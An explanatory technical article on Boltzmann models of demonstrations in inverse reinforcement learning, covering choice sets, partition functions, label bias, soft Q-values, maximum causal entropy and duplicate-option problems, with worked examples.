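# Choice Sets and Partition Functions in Boltzmann Models of Demonstrations

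## Demonstrations as choices among alternatives

A Boltzmann model of demonstrations is a statistical model of how people show a machine what to do. It treats a demonstration, such as guiding a robot arm or driving across town, as a noisy choice from a set of alternatives. People are more likely to choose options with higher reward, but they sometimes choose worse ones. The model is named after the Boltzmann distribution in statistical mechanics, which has the same exponential form. Economists call the formula the multinomial logit, and machine-learning researchers often call it the softmax.

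The model's main use is in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. A reward function gives behaviour a number, higher for what the person wants. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a known reward function and searches for behaviour that gets a high reward. That suits chess, where a win can count as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. But for many practical tasks, nobody knows what reward function to write down. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, repeat an older example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. The largest published application of IRL they know of fitted 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips, to learn how travellers trade traffic against distance, hills, safety and scenery.

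Behaviour alone does not determine the reward. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) point out in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal. Under a Boltzmann model, a zero reward makes every option equally likely, so any reward that makes the observed option more likely fits the demonstration better. The model also allows for the mistakes that real demonstrators make.

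### States, trajectories and features

The standard setting is a Markov decision process. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) defines this as a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for where the process starts, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, and a reward, plus a time limit or a discount on later rewards. A state might be the joint angles of a robot arm or the road segment a car is on, and an action might be a motor command or a turn at a junction. A trajectory, written ξ, is the whole sequence of states and actions from the start of the task to its end. In a deterministic environment, a person who chooses the actions also chooses the trajectory, but in a stochastic environment the trajectory depends partly on chance, so the person does not fully control it.

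Features are measurements that describe what happened along the way. Adding them up over a trajectory gives a vector Φ(ξ), and the usual simplification is a reward linear in that vector:

r_θ(ξ) = θ · Φ(ξ)

The learner estimates the weights θ. Ziebart and colleagues used 22 features to describe the routes of Pittsburgh taxi drivers: miles driven on each category of road, by type, speed and number of lanes, and counts of each kind of turn. Each weight is then the amount that a mile of local road, for example, or a hard left adds to or subtracts from a route's reward. The reward is linear for convenience, but the likelihood below accepts any reward function, including a neural network.

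### The likelihood and the Bayesian update

Let C be the choice set, the alternatives the model assumes the person was choosing among, and let c be the option the person took. The Boltzmann likelihood is

P(c | θ, C) = exp(β r_θ(c)) / Z(θ, C), where Z(θ, C) = Σ exp(β r_θ(c′)), summed over every c′ in C.

The partition function Z makes the probabilities add up to one, and it becomes an integral when the options form a continuum. The inverse temperature β sets how strongly reward affects the choice. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows without limit the person always takes the best option in C. In between, the odds of one option over another depend on the gap in their rewards. For example, at β = 4, an option whose reward is 0.25 higher than another's is e ≈ 2.7 times as likely to be chosen.

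Doubling every reward and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so choices identify only the product of β and the reward scale, as Pitis (2026) notes in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*. Modellers commonly set β in advance. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), a paper on learning rewards from people's preferences between model outputs, describes a fixed β as standard and proposes varying it with the reliability of each judgement.

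Two derivations support using an exponential rather than some other increasing function. Economists derive it from a person who always takes the best option, but whose reward for each option includes a random component that the observer cannot see. If those components follow a type 1 extreme value (Gumbel) distribution, the person's choice probabilities match the Boltzmann formula exactly. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, show instead that the Boltzmann distribution is the most random way to choose while keeping the average reward within a set margin of the best. Neither derivation makes the formula an accurate model of human psychology. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object that people depart from optimal choice systematically, for example through framing and anchoring effects, and that a model with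 only random noise misses this.

Once a demonstration arrives, Bayes' rule turns the likelihood into a belief about the weights:

P(θ | c, C) ∝ P(θ) × exp(β r_θ(c)) / Z(θ, C)

For N independent demonstrations from the same choice set, the learner multiplies N such fractions, which puts Z to the power N in the denominator. Z changes with θ, so the learner cannot drop it as a constant when comparing rewards. Options that the person never took affect what the learner concludes because they contribute to Z.

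### Implicit and explicit choice sets

If a robot shows a person two trajectories and asks which is better, C contains those two trajectories, and the formula compares only them. Jeon and colleagues call the choice set of a comparison explicit and that of a demonstration implicit. In their framework, a demonstrator chooses among all the trajectories they could have shown. An implicit set lets the learner draw on a person's search through far more options than anyone could list. But the learner never observes this set and may assume the wrong one, which can distort the inferred reward.

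Some feedback, such as a sentence or a button press, is not a trajectory and has no reward of its own. Jeon and colleagues therefore add a grounding function ψ, which maps each option c to a trajectory or a probability distribution over trajectories. The likelihood then uses the reward (or expected reward) of ψ(c) in place of r_θ(c). For example, when a person switches a robot off halfway through a task, the choice set consists of pressing the button and doing nothing. Pressing the button grounds to the robot's motion up to that moment followed by standing still, and doing nothing grounds to the motion the robot would have completed. The button press is therefore evidence that the first trajectory is better than the second. For demonstrations and comparisons, the grounding is trivial because the options are already trajectories.

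The alternatives to an instruction matter even when its literal meaning is clear. A robot that stands still obeys the instruction "Do not go into the water". But a person who wanted it to stand still would probably have said so, and a model whose choice set includes "Stand still" can infer that the person probably wanted something else.

The choice set also determines which parts of the reward a choice can provide information about. Adding the same amount to every option's reward multiplies the numerator and Z by the same factor, so the probability doesn't change. A feature with the same value for every option in C therefore cancels. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this on a small grid with a rug, where the reward has weights for staying off the rug, keeping it clean and reaching a goal. In their comparison, both trajectories reach the goal, so the person's choice gives no information about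 how much they value reaching it. The demonstration does give this information, because its alternatives include trajectories that stop short of the goal. A physical correction of the robot's path is also uninformative about the goal, since every available correction ends there.

### How the alternatives enter the gradient

Many methods skip the full posterior and look for the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. For a linear reward, the logarithm of the likelihood is

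log P(c | θ, C) = β θ · Φ(c) − log Z(θ, C)

Differentiating the first term with respect to θ gives βΦ(c). For the second, the chain rule gives

∇ log Z = (1/Z) Σ βΦ(c′) exp(β θ · Φ(c′)) = β Σ P(c′ | θ, C) Φ(c′)

and the last sum is just the average feature vector of an option drawn from the model. Hence

∇ log P(c | θ, C) = β [Φ(c) − E Φ(c′)], with c′ drawn from P(· | θ, C).

The gradient is the observed features minus the features expected under the model, times β. If the person drove fewer miles on local roads than expected under the model, the weight on local roads goes down. The observed features come from the data, so the choice set C affects the gradient only through the expected features. Each alternative counts there in proportion to its current probability, so an option that is very unlikely under the current weights hardly changes the estimate.

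Differentiating once more gives −β² times the covariance of the features across the choice set, so with a fixed, finite C, every local maximum of the log-likelihood is a global maximum. At any finite maximum, expected and observed features match. Ziebart and colleagues derive the same gradient for paths and use an earlier result to show that, when the features match, behaviour drawn from the model earns the same average reward as the demonstrator under any reward linear in those features, including the unknown true one. Matching does not guarantee that the learned weights are correct, and if the demonstrator did badly, the model does equally badly.

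### An illustration: spilled coffee

Suppose a person steers a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee, and spills 75% of the coffee. (*I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) uses this scenario; the numbers here are illustrative.) Let x be the fraction spilled. The learner gives a prior probability of one half to each of two hypotheses: "wants no spill", with reward −x, and "wants spill", with reward +x. With β = 4, spilling 75% has a numerator of e⁻³ ≈ 0.0498 under the first hypothesis and e³ ≈ 20.09 under the second. Only the choice set changes between the rows of this table.

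| Spills in C | Likelihood if "wants no spill" | Likelihood if "wants spill" | Posterior for "wants no spill" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75%, 100% | e⁻³ / (e⁻³ + e⁻⁴) = 0.0498 / 0.0681 = 0.731 | e³ / (e³ + e⁴) = 20.09 / 74.68 = 0.269 | 0.731 / (0.731 + 0.269) = 73% |
| 50%, 75%, 100% | e⁻³ / (e⁻² + e⁻³ + e⁻⁴) = 0.0498 / 0.2034 = 0.245 | e³ / (e² + e³ + e⁴) = 20.09 / 82.07 = 0.245 | 0.245 / (0.245 + 0.245) = 50% |
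| 0%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 100% | e⁻³ / (1 + e⁻¹ + e⁻² + e⁻³ + e⁻⁴) = 0.0498 / 1.5713 = 0.032 | e³ / (1 + e + e² + e³ + e⁴) = 20.09 / 85.79 = 0.234 | 0.032 / (0.032 + 0.234) = 12% |

The numerators favour "wants spill" by about 403 to 1 in every row, so the rows differ only because of their partition functions. When the only alternative was to empty the cup, spilling 75% looks like an effort to save some coffee. If 50% is also an option, 75% is exactly in the middle and favours neither hypothesis. With the full range available, the demonstration favours "wants spill", because someone who disliked spills would have passed up three better options, compared with only one for someone who liked them.

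The gradient leads to the same conclusion. With x as the single feature and θ as its weight, the model chooses at random when θ = 0. Its expected spill is then 87.5% for the smallest set, 75% for the middle one and 50% for the largest. Subtracting each from the observed 75% and multiplying by β gives gradients of −0.5, 0 and +1, so the smallest set moves θ away from spilling, the middle one leaves it unchanged and the largest moves it towards spilling. With all five options, the likelihood peaks at θ ≈ 0.57, a moderate preference for spilling, where the model's average spill matches the person's 75%. With only two options there is no finite peak, because 75% is the smallest possible spill and the model's average can approach it but never reach it.

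More data of the same kind do not make the learners agree. After three identical demonstrations, the learner that assumes two options gives "wants no spill" a probability of 95%, and the learner that assumes five gives it 0.2%. Both apply Bayes' rule correctly, but they differ in their assumptions about what else the person could have done, and the spilled coffee provides no evidence about that.

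Even researchers who share a framework differ on which alternatives belong in C. Jeon and colleagues treat a demonstration as one choice among whole trajectories. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites that framework but splits a demonstration into a series of choices among single actions, scoring each action by its Q-value, the total future reward expected after taking it and then acting well. C could also be narrower, containing only the trajectories the demonstrator could perform, or only those that came to mind. When C is huge, Z also becomes hard to compute. Summing over five spills is easy, but a task with four actions at each of 50 steps has about 10³⁰ action sequences, and Z changes every time the learner changes θ.

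## Single actions or whole trajectories as the alternatives

A demonstration with 50 steps and four possible actions at each step can be modeled as one choice among whole trajectories or as 50 separate choices among four actions. If the alternatives are single actions, each partition function has only four terms. But the learner has to score each action by what it leads to, not just by its immediate reward, because a slow side street may be the start of the fastest route. Computing these scores takes a lot of computation. The two models can also assign different probabilities to the same demonstration, so which one the learner uses can affect the inferred reward.

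### Scoring actions by their Q-values

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use single actions. If a person in state s takes action a, the likelihood is

P(a | s, r) = exp(β Q*(s, a)) / Z(s), where Z(s) = Σ exp(β Q*(s, a′)), summed over the actions a′ available in s.

Q*(s, a) is the optimal Q-value, which assumes that the person acts optimally after taking a. It satisfies the Bellman equation,

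Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[max Q*(s′, a′)]

Here the maximum is over the next action a′, the average is over the states s′ that action a might lead to, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Multiplying the probabilities of all the steps gives the likelihood of the whole demonstration. Ramachandran and Amir base this product on two assumptions. The first is that the person is trying to maximise total reward rather than, for example, exploring. The second is that the person follows a stationary policy, a rule for choosing actions that depends only on the current state and not on the time or on what happened earlier. Someone who gets better at the task during the demonstration violates the second assumption, as does someone who settles on a plan at the start and sticks to it regardless of what happens.

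The sum in Z(s) is short, but finding Q* means solving a planning problem. The best action now depends on the best actions later, so changing the reward in one state can alter Q-values throughout the environment. A Bayesian learner may compare thousands of candidate rewards, and in principle it has to plan again for each one.

Ramachandran and Amir reduce this computation with PolicyWalk, an algorithm that moves through the space of reward functions in small random steps and spends more time where the posterior probability is higher. At each point it stores the optimal policy for the current reward. For a fixed policy, the Q-values are a linear function of the rewards, so the algorithm can quickly compute them for the next candidate reward. It then checks whether any action has a higher Q-value than the policy's action. If none does, the old policy is still optimal and these Q-values are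 Q*. Otherwise it replans from the old policy, which usually takes only a few steps because the reward has changed only slightly.

Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid planning altogether by working backwards. Their algorithm, ValueWalk, proposes a set of Q-values and calculates the reward that would produce them. Rearranging the Bellman equation gives

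r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[max Q(s′, a′)]

which takes only simple arithmetic once Q is known. The proposed Q-values go into the likelihood, and the reward goes into the prior. A correction factor accounts for the fact that the prior is over rewards while the sampling is over Q-values, although Bajgar and colleagues found that leaving it out made little difference. With a smooth substitute for the maximum, the whole calculation is differentiable. The sampler can then use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which follows the gradient to make long moves that it is still likely to accept.

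Bajgar and colleagues timed the algorithms on small grids. The table gives the seconds each one needed per effective sample. The effective sample count adjusts for the similarity between successive samples.

| Algorithm | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

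With 144 states, ValueWalk was 320 times as fast as the original PolicyWalk. The better sampler contributes a factor of about 13, and working backwards contributes the remaining factor of 24. On the nine-state grid, PolicyWalk and ValueWalk produced matching posteriors. ValueWalk is still slow on larger problems. On three simulated control tasks with continuous states, such as balancing a pole on a cart, it took 2 to 19 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 1 to 5 minutes for a method that approximates the posterior.

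Single actions also lose some of their advantage when the actions are continuous, as with the motor commands of a robot arm, because Z(s) is then an integral. Bajgar and colleagues approximate it with a sample of actions. This works when an action has only a few dimensions, but the number of samples needed grows quickly with each extra dimension.

### Whole trajectories and label bias

In the trajectory-level model of Ziebart and colleagues, every trajectory competes directly with every other:

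P(ξ | θ) = exp(θ · Φ(ξ)) / Z(θ), with Z(θ) summed over all the trajectories the person could have taken.

There is no separate β because the scale of θ does the same job.

Ziebart and colleagues compare the two models on three equally good paths from A to B. Paths 1 and 2 leave A on the same road and split later, while path 3 leaves A on a different road. The trajectory-level model gives each path a probability of one third. In the action-level model, a driver at A chooses between two roads with the same Q-value and takes each half the time. Drivers on the shared road then split evenly, so path 3 gets 50% and paths 1 and 2 get 25% each. The action-level probabilities depend on the direction of travel. If the three paths reach B by separate roads, a driver going back from B to A starts with a three-way choice, and each path gets one third.

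This distortion has the name label bias, from research on models that label sequences. A little algebra shows where it comes from. Let V*(s) be the highest Q-value in state s. In a deterministic environment without discounting, the action-level model gives a trajectory that starts in s₀ the probability

If the demonstrator chooses among single actions at each state, the probability of a trajectory ξ is P(ξ) = exp(β[r(ξ) − V*(s₀)]) / [D(s₀) × D(s₁) × …], where D(s) = Σ exp(β[Q*(s, a) − V*(s)]), summed over the actions a in s.

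The numerator depends only on how far the trajectory's reward falls short of the best possible, but the denominator depends on which states the trajectory passes through. D(s) lies between 1 and the number of actions in s, and is roughly the number of good options there. Path 3 passes one junction with two equally good options, so its denominator is 2. Paths 1 and 2 pass two such junctions, so theirs is 4. In the trajectory-level model, all three have the same denominator, Z.

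As a result, the most probable path under the action-level model may not have the highest reward. If path 3's reward is 0.5 lower than that of the others and β = 1, the action-level model gives path 3 a probability of 38% and the others 31% each. The trajectory-level model gives path 3 23% and the others 38% each.

Label bias also affects the inferred reward. Suppose that β = 1 and a third of drivers take each path. A trajectory-level learner infers that the paths are equally good. But only one driver in three takes the road to path 3 at A, so an action-level learner infers that path 3's reward is log 2 ≈ 0.69 lower than that of the others. If instead half the drivers take path 3 and a quarter take each of the others, the action-level learner infers equal rewards, and the trajectory-level learner infers that path 3's reward is 0.69 higher. Which learner is right depends on how the drivers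 choose.

### The Pittsburgh taxi test

Ziebart and colleagues tested both models on GPS data from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh, who drove over 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. The road network had more than 300,000 segments. They divided the data into about 13,000 trips and discarded roughly 30% of them as too short, too cyclic or too noisy. They trained the models on a fifth of the remaining trips and tested them on the other 7,403. Each model had to predict a trip's route from its start and destination.

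| Model | Average share of the route matched | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route by expected travel time | 72.38% | 43.12% | n/a |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | n/a |
| Action-level, most probable route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action-level, cheapest route | 77.74% | 50.75% | n/a |
| Trajectory-level | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

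Maximum margin planning fits a reward that makes the demonstrated routes better than the alternatives by a margin, but it does not produce probabilities. The trajectory-level model did best on every measure. The differences were statistically significant, but it beat the action-level model in route matching by only about 1.5 percentage points.

Most of that lead seems to come from better weights. The "cheapest route" row uses the weights from the action-level model but predicts the route with the highest reward under those weights, so label bias cannot distort the prediction itself. This change closes less than a third of the gap.

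The log probabilities differ by 1.06, so (assuming natural logarithms) the trajectory-level model gave a typical trip almost three times the probability that the action-level model did. Part of this difference may be due to a smaller choice set. To save computation and limit loops, Ziebart and colleagues trained their model on a fixed class of "reasonably good paths" instead of all paths up to a certain length. If they used the same class to calculate the test probabilities, leaving out bad paths made Z smaller and raised the probability of every remaining path, while the action-level model still gave some probability to detours and loops.

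### Soft Q-values

In a deterministic environment, the trajectory-level model is equivalent to a series of softmax choices among single actions. To see why, set β = 1 and let V(s) be the logarithm of the partition function for all trajectories that start in s:

V(s) = log Σ exp(r(ξ)), summed over every trajectory ξ from s to the end of the task.

Now group these trajectories by their first action. If action a leads to state s′, each trajectory in its group earns r(s, a) plus whatever it earns from s′ onwards. The group therefore contributes exp(r(s, a)) × exp(V(s′)) to the sum. The logarithm of this contribution is the soft Q-value of a, which gives the soft Bellman equation:

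Q_soft(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′), where V(s) = log Σ exp(Q_soft(s, a)), summed over the actions a in s.

The probability that the person starts with a is that group's share of the total:

P(a | s) = exp(Q_soft(s, a)) / exp(V(s)) = exp(r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s))

Multiplying these probabilities along a trajectory adds their exponents. Each V(s′) cancels the −V(s) of the next step, which leaves exp(r(ξ) − V(s₀)). Since exp(V(s₀)) is Z, this is the trajectory-level formula. Gleave and Toyer give a full proof. The terms cancel exactly only without discounting, because they don't match when γ is below 1.

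Both models are therefore softmaxes over the same actions and differ only in the Q-value. Q* assumes that the best action follows at every later step, so it takes a maximum over later actions. The soft Q-value assumes that later choices are also softmax choices, so it takes a log-sum-exp. For a general β, the soft value of a state is (1/β) log Σ exp(β Q_soft). With n actions, this is at least the highest soft Q-value in that state and exceeds it by at most log(n)/β. With four actions and β = 4, the excess is at most 0.35 per step, but it can add up to 17 over 50 steps. As β goes to infinity, the soft Q-values approach Q*, but the two models can still give different probabilities to exactly tied options, such as the three equally good paths.

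Soft Q-values remove label bias from the three-path example. If every path has reward r, the road to path 3 has a soft Q-value of r, and the shared road has log(eʳ + eʳ) = r + log 2. Drivers are then twice as likely to take the shared road as the road to path 3, so each path has probability one third.

Dynamic discrete choice models from economics explain why the shared road is worth an extra log 2 even though it leads to paths that are no better. These models extend the Gumbel derivation of the softmax to sequences by giving every action at every step its own hidden random reward, or shock. A driver on the shared road will see the shocks for both branches before choosing between them, and with Gumbel shocks, having two equally good options instead of one is worth exactly log 2 on average. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* (Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues, 2021)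 shows that a standard estimator for such models is equivalent to IRL with soft Q-values when the reward is linear in the features. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) derives the same equation both from these shocks and from a bonus for acting unpredictably, and shows that applying it repeatedly converges to a unique solution when γ is below 1.

On this reading, soft Q-values suit a driver who expects to learn something on the way, such as how bad the traffic is. They are harder to justify if the randomness represents mistakes, since an extra chance to make a mistake isn't an advantage.

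The two kinds of Q-value can rank actions differently. Suppose one action leads to a single route with reward 1, and another leads to a junction with ten routes, each with reward 0.5. Q* is 1 for the first action and 0.5 for the second, but the soft Q-value of the second is 0.5 + log 10 ≈ 2.8. With β = 1, a person who follows the soft model takes the second action 86% of the time. A learner that assumes Q* would wrongly infer that the second action leads to the better route. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) identifies which departures from the Q* model still let the learner recover the optimal behaviour. Choosing by soft Q-values is not one of them, because people who choose this way may often take suboptimal actions.

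### When outcomes depend on chance

In the taxi model, a driver who turns onto a road always ends up on it. To extend their model to actions with uncertain results, Ziebart and colleagues imagine that chance has already settled what every action would lead to in every state. The environment is then deterministic, so the trajectory-level formula applies, and averaging over all the ways that chance could have settled things gives the final probabilities. This is usually too expensive to compute. They therefore assume that randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour and that Z is the same however chance turns out. The result is

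P(ξ | θ) ≈ [exp(θ · Φ(ξ)) / Z(θ)] × the probability of each state change along ξ, given the action taken.

A simple gamble shows the problem with this approximation. Suppose a person can take a sure reward of 2 or a gamble that pays 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. The gamble is worth 1 on average, so with β = 1 a softmax over expected reward gives it a probability of e / (e + e²) = 27%. In the path approximation, there are three trajectories:

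| Trajectory | exp(reward) × chance | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble and win 10 | e¹⁰ × 0.1 = 2,202.6 | 99.6% |
| Gamble and win nothing | 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 | 0.04% |
| Take the sure 2 | e² × 1 = 7.4 | 0.3% |

The model now gives a 99.7% probability that the person takes the gamble, and almost all of that probability is on winning. But nobody can win this gamble more than 10% of the time. Gleave and Toyer explain the error by moving the chance factor into the exponent. The winning trajectory then has a score of 10 + log 0.1 ≈ 7.7, as if the person could guarantee a win by giving up 2.3 units of reward.

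The assumption that Z is the same however chance turns out fails badly here, because Z is about 22,034 if the gamble is going to win and 8.4 if it is going to lose. Without that assumption, the full average puts the probability of taking the gamble at a more sensible 21%. But it still treats the person as if they knew the outcome in advance, so they would win 48% of the gambles they took.

A learner that uses the approximation can badly misread sensible behaviour. Suppose the weight θ on money is unknown and the person takes the sure 2 every time. With a softmax over expected reward, a higher θ always fits better, so the learner infers that the person wants money. In the path approximation, the probability of taking the sure 2 peaks at θ ≈ 0.08 and never exceeds 51%, so the learner infers that the person hardly cares about money.

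Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, offer a repair. The original model comes from the principle of maximum entropy, which selects the most spread-out probability distribution that still matches the observed features. Entropy measures that spread. When outcomes are random, the entropy of a trajectory includes the randomness of the environment as well as that of the person's choices. Maximising the total therefore favours actions with uncertain results, as Gleave and Toyer point out. Causal entropy includes only the randomness of the choices:

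H = Σ H(aₜ | s₁, …, sₜ, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁), summed over the steps t.

Each term is the uncertainty about an action given only what has happened so far, so later states cannot influence earlier actions. Maximising H while matching the features gives a softmax over soft Q-values, with a soft Bellman equation that averages over the next state:

Q_soft(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]

Without discounting, the path approximation uses log E[exp(V(s′))] in place of E[V(s′)]. The two are equal when there is only one possible next state. Otherwise, taking the exponential before averaging lets a small chance of a very good outcome dominate. This gives the gamble a value of 7.7 instead of 1. With E[V(s′)], the probability of choosing the gamble is 27%, the same as for a softmax over expected reward.

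Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey also prove that, when each action must be predicted before later states are known, maximum causal entropy has the lowest worst-case prediction error (measured by log loss) of all models that match the features. The 2008 approximation, which averages over future states, has no such guarantee. The distinction is still easy to miss, and *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games* (2024) corrects an earlier statement of the solution that uses the plain reward instead of the soft Q-value.

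### Replanning at each step or committing to a plan

The trajectory-level formula naturally describes someone who picks a whole route before setting off and then follows it. In a deterministic environment, it describes equally well someone who decides at each junction using soft Q-values, so an observer cannot tell from the routes alone which of the two a person is doing. The two differ when outcomes are random. For example, if a road might turn out to be blocked, a driver committed to a fixed sequence of turns cannot respond, but a driver who follows the maximum causal entropy model can, because each action depends on the current state.

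The action-level model with Q* suits a person who replans at every step, always knows the best way to continue and sometimes slips when carrying it out. An expert using an unreliable joystick might be an example. The model also assumes that the person ignores possible later slips when choosing what to do now.

Both models assume that the person can evaluate everything that might follow. People often plan only a few steps ahead, carry out that partial plan and then plan again. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) modelled this behaviour, with a random limit on how much the person searches before acting. They tested the model on a puzzle in which a character has to collect keys, unlock doors and reach one of three gems. Eight people watched ten attempts and judged which gem the character wanted. The replanning model's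 inferences correlated with their judgements at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for a model with softmax choices at each step.

A larger study by Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, shows why the step-by-step model does worse. In one attempt, the character wants a red gem behind two doors but uses a key on the first door without collecting the others it needs. When that door opens, human observers become confident that the character wants the red gem. The step-by-step model instead assigns more probability to the yellow gem, because the red one is now out of reach and a good planner who wanted it would not have used the key that way. A trajectory-level model would have similar trouble, since a path that never reaches the red gem earns no reward for it. Across 16 attempts, the replanning model's correlation with human judgements was 0.87. Models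 with noise only in the actions did slightly better on attempts where the only mistakes were slips, such as a few steps in the wrong direction.

These correlations measure how observers interpret behaviour, which may differ from how demonstrators choose. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues also tested their method on attempts by five people who solved the puzzles themselves. Three-quarters of the way through an attempt, it ranked the person's true goal first 79% of the time in the gem puzzle, which has three possible goals, and 73% of the time in a block-stacking puzzle with five. But they tested only their own method. A direct comparison of the action-level and trajectory-level models on demonstrators' own choices is possible with the taxi data, and it slightly favours whole trajectories. However, taxi drivers know their city well, and a wrong turn seldom makes the destination unreachable, so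 the data are a weak test of either model for people who plan badly.

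## Similar and duplicate trajectories

The trajectory-level model removes label bias, but it treats overlapping paths as fully separate options. Ben-Akiva and Bierlaire's *Discrete Choice Methods and Their Applications to Short Term Travel Decisions* argues against this with almost the same three-path network. In their example, a commuter can take path 1 or path 2, and path 2 splits into two variants, 2a and 2b, for a short stretch. All three routes take equally long. As the stretch gets shorter, 2a and 2b become practically the same route, so Ben-Akiva and Bierlaire expect probabilities close to 50%, 25% and 25%. The Boltzmann model gives each route one third, however short the stretch is.

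### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

The cause is a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA): the odds between two options do not depend on what else is available. In a Boltzmann model, both probabilities have the same partition function, which cancels:

P(a | C) / P(b | C) = exp(β[r(a) − r(b)])

A new option therefore reduces the probability of every existing option by the same proportion. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce built a theory of choice on this property in 1959, and the economist Gérard Debreu objected a year later. In the usual textbook version of his objection, a traveller is equally likely to take a car or a blue bus, and the bus company then adds a red bus that is identical except for its colour. The traveller should still take the car half the time and divide the other half between the buses. But IIA keeps the odds between the car and the blue bus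 at one to one, so the car's share falls to a third. *Debreu's choice model* (Blavatskyy, 2024) notes that Debreu's own example used a Debussy quartet, a Beethoven symphony, and the same symphony under another conductor.

The error grows with the number of duplicates. Pitis considers a language model choosing among 11 responses with equal Q-values, where ten are paraphrases of each other and one has a different meaning. The Boltzmann model gives the paraphrases 10/11 ≈ 91% of the probability and the distinct response 9%. The same error can occur when a learner infers rewards from choices. If a person values all the responses equally but treats the ten paraphrases as one answer and picks the distinct response half the time, a Boltzmann learner with β = 1 infers that the distinct response has a reward log 10 ≈ 2.3 higher than the paraphrases.

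Duplicate options are not always obvious. In *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization*, Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014) point out that a traveller who cares about colour would not treat the red and blue buses as the same. They define duplicates by behaviour, so two options are duplicates if swapping one for the other never changes the probability of choosing anything else.

This problem is common with trajectories. Shifting a robot arm's path by a millimetre creates a new trajectory with nearly the same features and reward. The number of such neighbours varies from path to path. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee et al., 2020) gives the example of paths that squeeze between two obstacles or run close to the arm's joint limits, which have fewer neighbours than paths through open space. A Boltzmann model assigns more probability to the open space simply because more trajectories pass through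 it.

### Counting options in a continuous space

The modeller cannot count the options when they form a continuum, and so has to choose a reference measure, which is a rule for how much each region contributes to Z. The usual choice is ordinary length, area or volume, but these depend on the coordinates.

For example, suppose a driver covers 60 km at a constant speed between 30 and 60 km/h, so the trip takes between 60 and 120 minutes. If all speeds have the same reward and Z is an integral over speed, the driver has a 50% chance of going faster than 45 km/h, which means finishing in under 80 minutes. If Z is an integral over duration, that chance is (80 − 60)/(120 − 60) ≈ 33%, even though the rewards are the same.

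The inferred reward changes too. Suppose the reward is θ times the speed and the driver goes at 45 km/h. In the speed model, the average speed at θ = 0 is also 45 km/h, so the gradient is zero there and the learner infers that the driver doesn't care about speed. In the duration model, the average speed at θ = 0 is 60 × log 2 ≈ 41.6 km/h, so the learner infers that the driver likes to go fast. Converting the duration model to speeds multiplies the density at speed v by a factor proportional to 1/v². This is equivalent to adding −(2/β) log v to the reward, and the learner raises θ to compensate.

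Replacing the continuum with a grid does not solve the problem. A grid with steps of 5 km/h and a grid with steps of 10 minutes both have seven options here, but three options in the speed grid are faster than 45 km/h, compared with two in the duration grid.

Pitis describes the reference measure as an additional modelling input. Soft Actor-Critic, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, uses ordinary volume in the designer's chosen action coordinates as its reference measure. Discrete models have a similar input, the weight each trajectory gets before rewards are considered. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows that maximum entropy IRL and relative entropy IRL differ only in these weights. Relative entropy IRL multiplies each trajectory's weight by the probability that a baseline policy would take its actions. For trajectories of equal length, maximum entropy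 IRL is the special case in which the baseline policy acts at random.

### Weighting trajectories by their similarity

Bobu and colleagues propose a model called LESS (Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections), which reduces the weight of a trajectory that has many similar alternatives. It builds on the attribute rule of Gul and colleagues, in which a person first chooses an attribute and then an option that has it:

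P(o) = Σ [w(x) / Σ w(x′)] × [s(x, o) / Σ s(x, o′)]

The outer sum is over the attributes x of option o. The value w(x) measures how desirable x is, and s(x, o) measures how strongly o has x. The inner sums are over all the attributes and all the options in the choice set.

Gul and colleagues apply the rule to three buses and a train. If "bus" has value 3 and "train" has value 2, a person choosing between one bus and the train picks the bus 60% of the time. With all four available, the person still picks some bus 60% of the time, so each bus gets 20% and the train gets 40%. A Boltzmann model that fits the two-way choices would give the train only 18%.

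In LESS, a trajectory's whole feature vector Φ(ξ) is its only attribute. If trajectories have exactly the same features, they share the probability of a single option. To deal with near-duplicates, Bobu and colleagues replace exact equality with a measure of similarity:

p(ξ) ∝ exp(β r(ξ)) / ∫ s(ξ, ξ′) dξ′

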